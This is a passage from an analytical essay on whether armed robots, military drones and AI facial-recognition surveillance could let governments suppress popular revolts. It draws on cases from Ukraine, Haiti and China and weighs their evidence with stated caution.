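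Armed robots have already fought. In July 2026 an unmanned boat landed a robot armed with a machine gun on a Russian-held shore, where it engaged targets. A single robot costing $10,000 to $30,000 held a position that would otherwise have needed infantry, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones stopped a larger attack in the autumn.

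Robots can sometimes compel people as well as kill them, which matters for controlling a population. According to the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov, cited in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered over one winter because of unmanned systems. But a soldier who surrenders wants to live and has somewhere to go, and it would be harder for a robot to move a thousand people who had sat down in a road.

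All of these machines need people. Bidochko writes that each extra drone generally requires another operator, and cites a robotics company head's estimate that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most of the rest follow set paths or avoid simple obstacles, while an operator makes the important decisions. Some robots now have software that helps the operator detect targets. The fleet also needs repair teams, spare parts and a reliable radio or satellite link, often Starlink, which an American company owns. Late in 2025 one brigade was losing two to five robots a day.

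A government can therefore wear out its robots as it can wear out its soldiers. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports the Ukrainian view that losing these robots is forcing Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs again. The figure of over 4,000 is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022.

The front line in Ukraine is a harder place for robots than a capital city would be. It has mines, shell craters, jamming and enemy drones, while a city in revolt would have paved streets and charging points, and the protesters would start with little besides stones and petrol bombs. But the robots in Ukraine work alongside a population that mostly wants them to succeed. Police robots in a hostile city would work among people who could block their way, cover their cameras or follow the technicians home.

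Remote-controlled weapons may make popular revolution harder before autonomous ones do. An operator several miles away cannot hear a crowd pleading with him. A ruler can also select a few hundred operators for loyalty more easily than a whole army.

Haiti's government has come closest to this. In 2025 it created a task force armed with explosive drones to attack the gangs that hold much of the capital. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports Human Rights Watch's finding that drone strikes rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January. At least 17 of the dead were children, and 43 were adults who reportedly were not in any gang. The task force works outside the normal oversight of the national police and includes private contractors. One of them, Vectus Global, belongs to Erik Prince, who founded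 the security company Blackwater, and deployed nearly 200 people from various countries. The American ambassador confirmed that Vectus had a contract to supply drones, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*.

A weak government has already used human operators and ordinary drones to kill more than a thousand people at home, without having to rely on its regular police or a large army. The targets were armed gangs, though, and a drone that drops explosives is of little use for dispersing a peaceful crowd. The government also depends on a foreign company, which could leave when its contract ends or if Washington objects.

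Police elsewhere have done much less. In 2016 Dallas police became the first to kill a suspect with a robot, when they used one to set off explosives near a sniper. San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that would have allowed similar killings (Har and Lauer 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*), but reversed it within days after public protests. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) says in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no laws protect Americans from police who want to use armed drones and robots. That is a good reason to pass a law, but it does not mean that many police forces already have such machines. In Hong Kong the authorities fly drones with infrared cameras to catch people breaking smoking laws. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual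 Rights Newsletter 13* warns that the authorities could add facial recognition and use it to track protesters.

No government has yet deployed an autonomous force that could replace its soldiers or riot police. Governments have gone much further in automating the work of finding and watching people.

### Stopping a revolt before it starts

Writers on weapons and revolution have mostly asked what happens when a crowd meets an army. In 1892 Engels touched on how fear might prevent an uprising, but he wrote long before facial recognition cameras. If surveillance keeps a crowd from forming, soldiers never have to decide whether to fire on it.

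In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition does this in China. They took 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They compared these with 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

Agencies bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area around a city, rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Simply comparing places with more and less facial recognition is therefore misleading, because the places with the most are often the ones that had the most unrest.

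The researchers used the weather to get around this problem. When there are protests elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder, rain and visibility affect whether people in a particular city protest too. The researchers predicted each prefecture's unrest in each quarter from its weather. They then checked whether weather that favoured protest had less effect where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition.

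A one-standard-deviation increase in the technology reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. Where agencies had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, a similar increase reduced the effect by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies made no clear difference either, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run cities.

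A year after buying facial recognition technology, police departments in the study were also hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. The technology may therefore reduce the number of street police a ruler needs, and so the number who could refuse an order, as well as the number of protesters they meet.

These results warrant caution. The main estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, although it is firmer after the researchers allow for population. Governments chose where to buy the technology, so something else about those places could still explain part of the effect. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands or threats, although the pattern was similar for each type. Preventing a revolution is also much harder than reducing local unrest on a rainy or sunny day. Beraja and colleagues themselves warn against concluding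 that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, covers many more protests than Beraja's study. It matches 136,330 protests in China with cameras that the researchers located by running image-recognition software on 8.2 million street photographs. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras by themselves reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a few hundred metres away. The researchers think that people avoid cameras they can see, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. The paper reports only an association for facial recognition, because it does not use the weather to separate cause from effect, as Beraja's study does. Still, both studies indicate that cameras need software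 to reduce protest across a city.

Chinese people have nevertheless kept protesting. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) notes that recorded incidents of dissent have continued to rise as surveillance has expanded, and cites the Covid protests of 2022. It argues that surveillance makes protest harder to organise but does not settle grievances over unpaid wages or lost land. China's system also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations, so it is far from automatic.

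These findings are compatible, because protests could rise as people have more to complain about and still be fewer than they would have been without facial recognition. Nobody has measured how many protests China would have had without the technology, so the rising total doesn't show how well it works. The total does show that surveillance has not yet made protest impossible.

Small protests may also be a poor guide to large ones. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship (2025)* presents a mathematical model of how people decide whether to speak out. In the case where the government sees everything, each person compares their boldness, β, with the severity of the punishment, ψ. Those whose β is at least as large as ψ dissent exactly as much as they want to, and the rest censor themselves to avoid punishment. Perfect surveillance would thus leave only a bold minority dissenting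 openly.

A revolution needs many of the people who would fall silent. Even Beissinger's lowest figure for participation was 7 per cent of the population, and probably fewer people than that would protest regardless of the punishment. But each person's risk falls as a crowd grows, because the police cannot arrest everyone. The case above leaves this out, since each person's choice there does not depend on how many others are protesting. Surveillance probably protects a government most before a crowd becomes large.

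If this is right, much of the effect will not show up in success rates. Using the invented numbers again, suppose that without surveillance people would have risen 100 times and won 35 times. If surveillance stopped half of the risings at random, there would be 50 revolts and about 17 revolutions. The success rate would still be 35 per cent, so a historian who counted only the revolts that happened would see no change in it. If surveillance mainly stopped the weakest risings, the success rate would go up while the number of revolutions fell.

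*How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) quotes an MIT economist who thinks autocracies may come to look less violent for this reason. A drop in the number of people shot by soldiers could therefore be a bad sign.

Governments without China's network of local officials can now buy some of the same tools. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance systems, with Nigeria spending over $470 million. Spending is weak evidence that these systems work, since they also need people to maintain the cameras, update the databases and make arrests. Carrozza and colleagues think such sales may help governments that are still becoming authoritarian more than they help established dictatorships. Governments in the first group could not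 have built a system like China's from scratch.

### Limits of the record

The historical cases are few and are not a random sample. The fifteen revolutions in the table above all succeeded, so they show how governments fell but not how often a given route works. The forty cases in the study of armies include failures, but they span almost seventy years and exclude both armed revolts and movements that faced little repression.

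A larger gap in the historical record is the revolts that nobody attempted. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* argues that loyal security forces help to explain why many dictatorships rarely face mass protest. Russell had said much the same about South Africa. Beissinger's finding that strong armies do not deter urban revolts is compatible with this, because a strong army may be disloyal. If people rise mainly when they suspect that the soldiers will waver, the revolts we know about overstate how often soldiers waver. Automated forces might increase the number of countries where nobody attempts a revolt.

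The closest equivalent to an automated army in these cases is an unusually loyal one. GIGA's *The Dictator's Endgame*, which summarises the forty-case project, reports that armies were more likely to crush protests when a civilian dictator had filled their leadership with loyalists from particular ethnic groups. Bahrain's security forces in 2011 and Iran's Revolutionary Guards in January 2026 also held together. These cases suggest that governments with a low *d* usually win, and that rulers could achieve a low *d* long before AI.

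Not every ruler can rely on a loyal minority, since it may be too small to hold a large country. Machines might offer the same protection to any ruler who could afford them and keep them supplied. But robots would need someone to direct them and keep them working, whereas the Guards will fight without detailed orders to defend their families and property.

As of 2026, Ukraine's robots fight another army, Haiti's drones attack gangs, and China's cameras mostly help the police with local protests. No ruler has yet sent machines to clear a million people from the centre of a capital, so nobody knows how many operators and technicians that would take, or how many of them would turn up for work.
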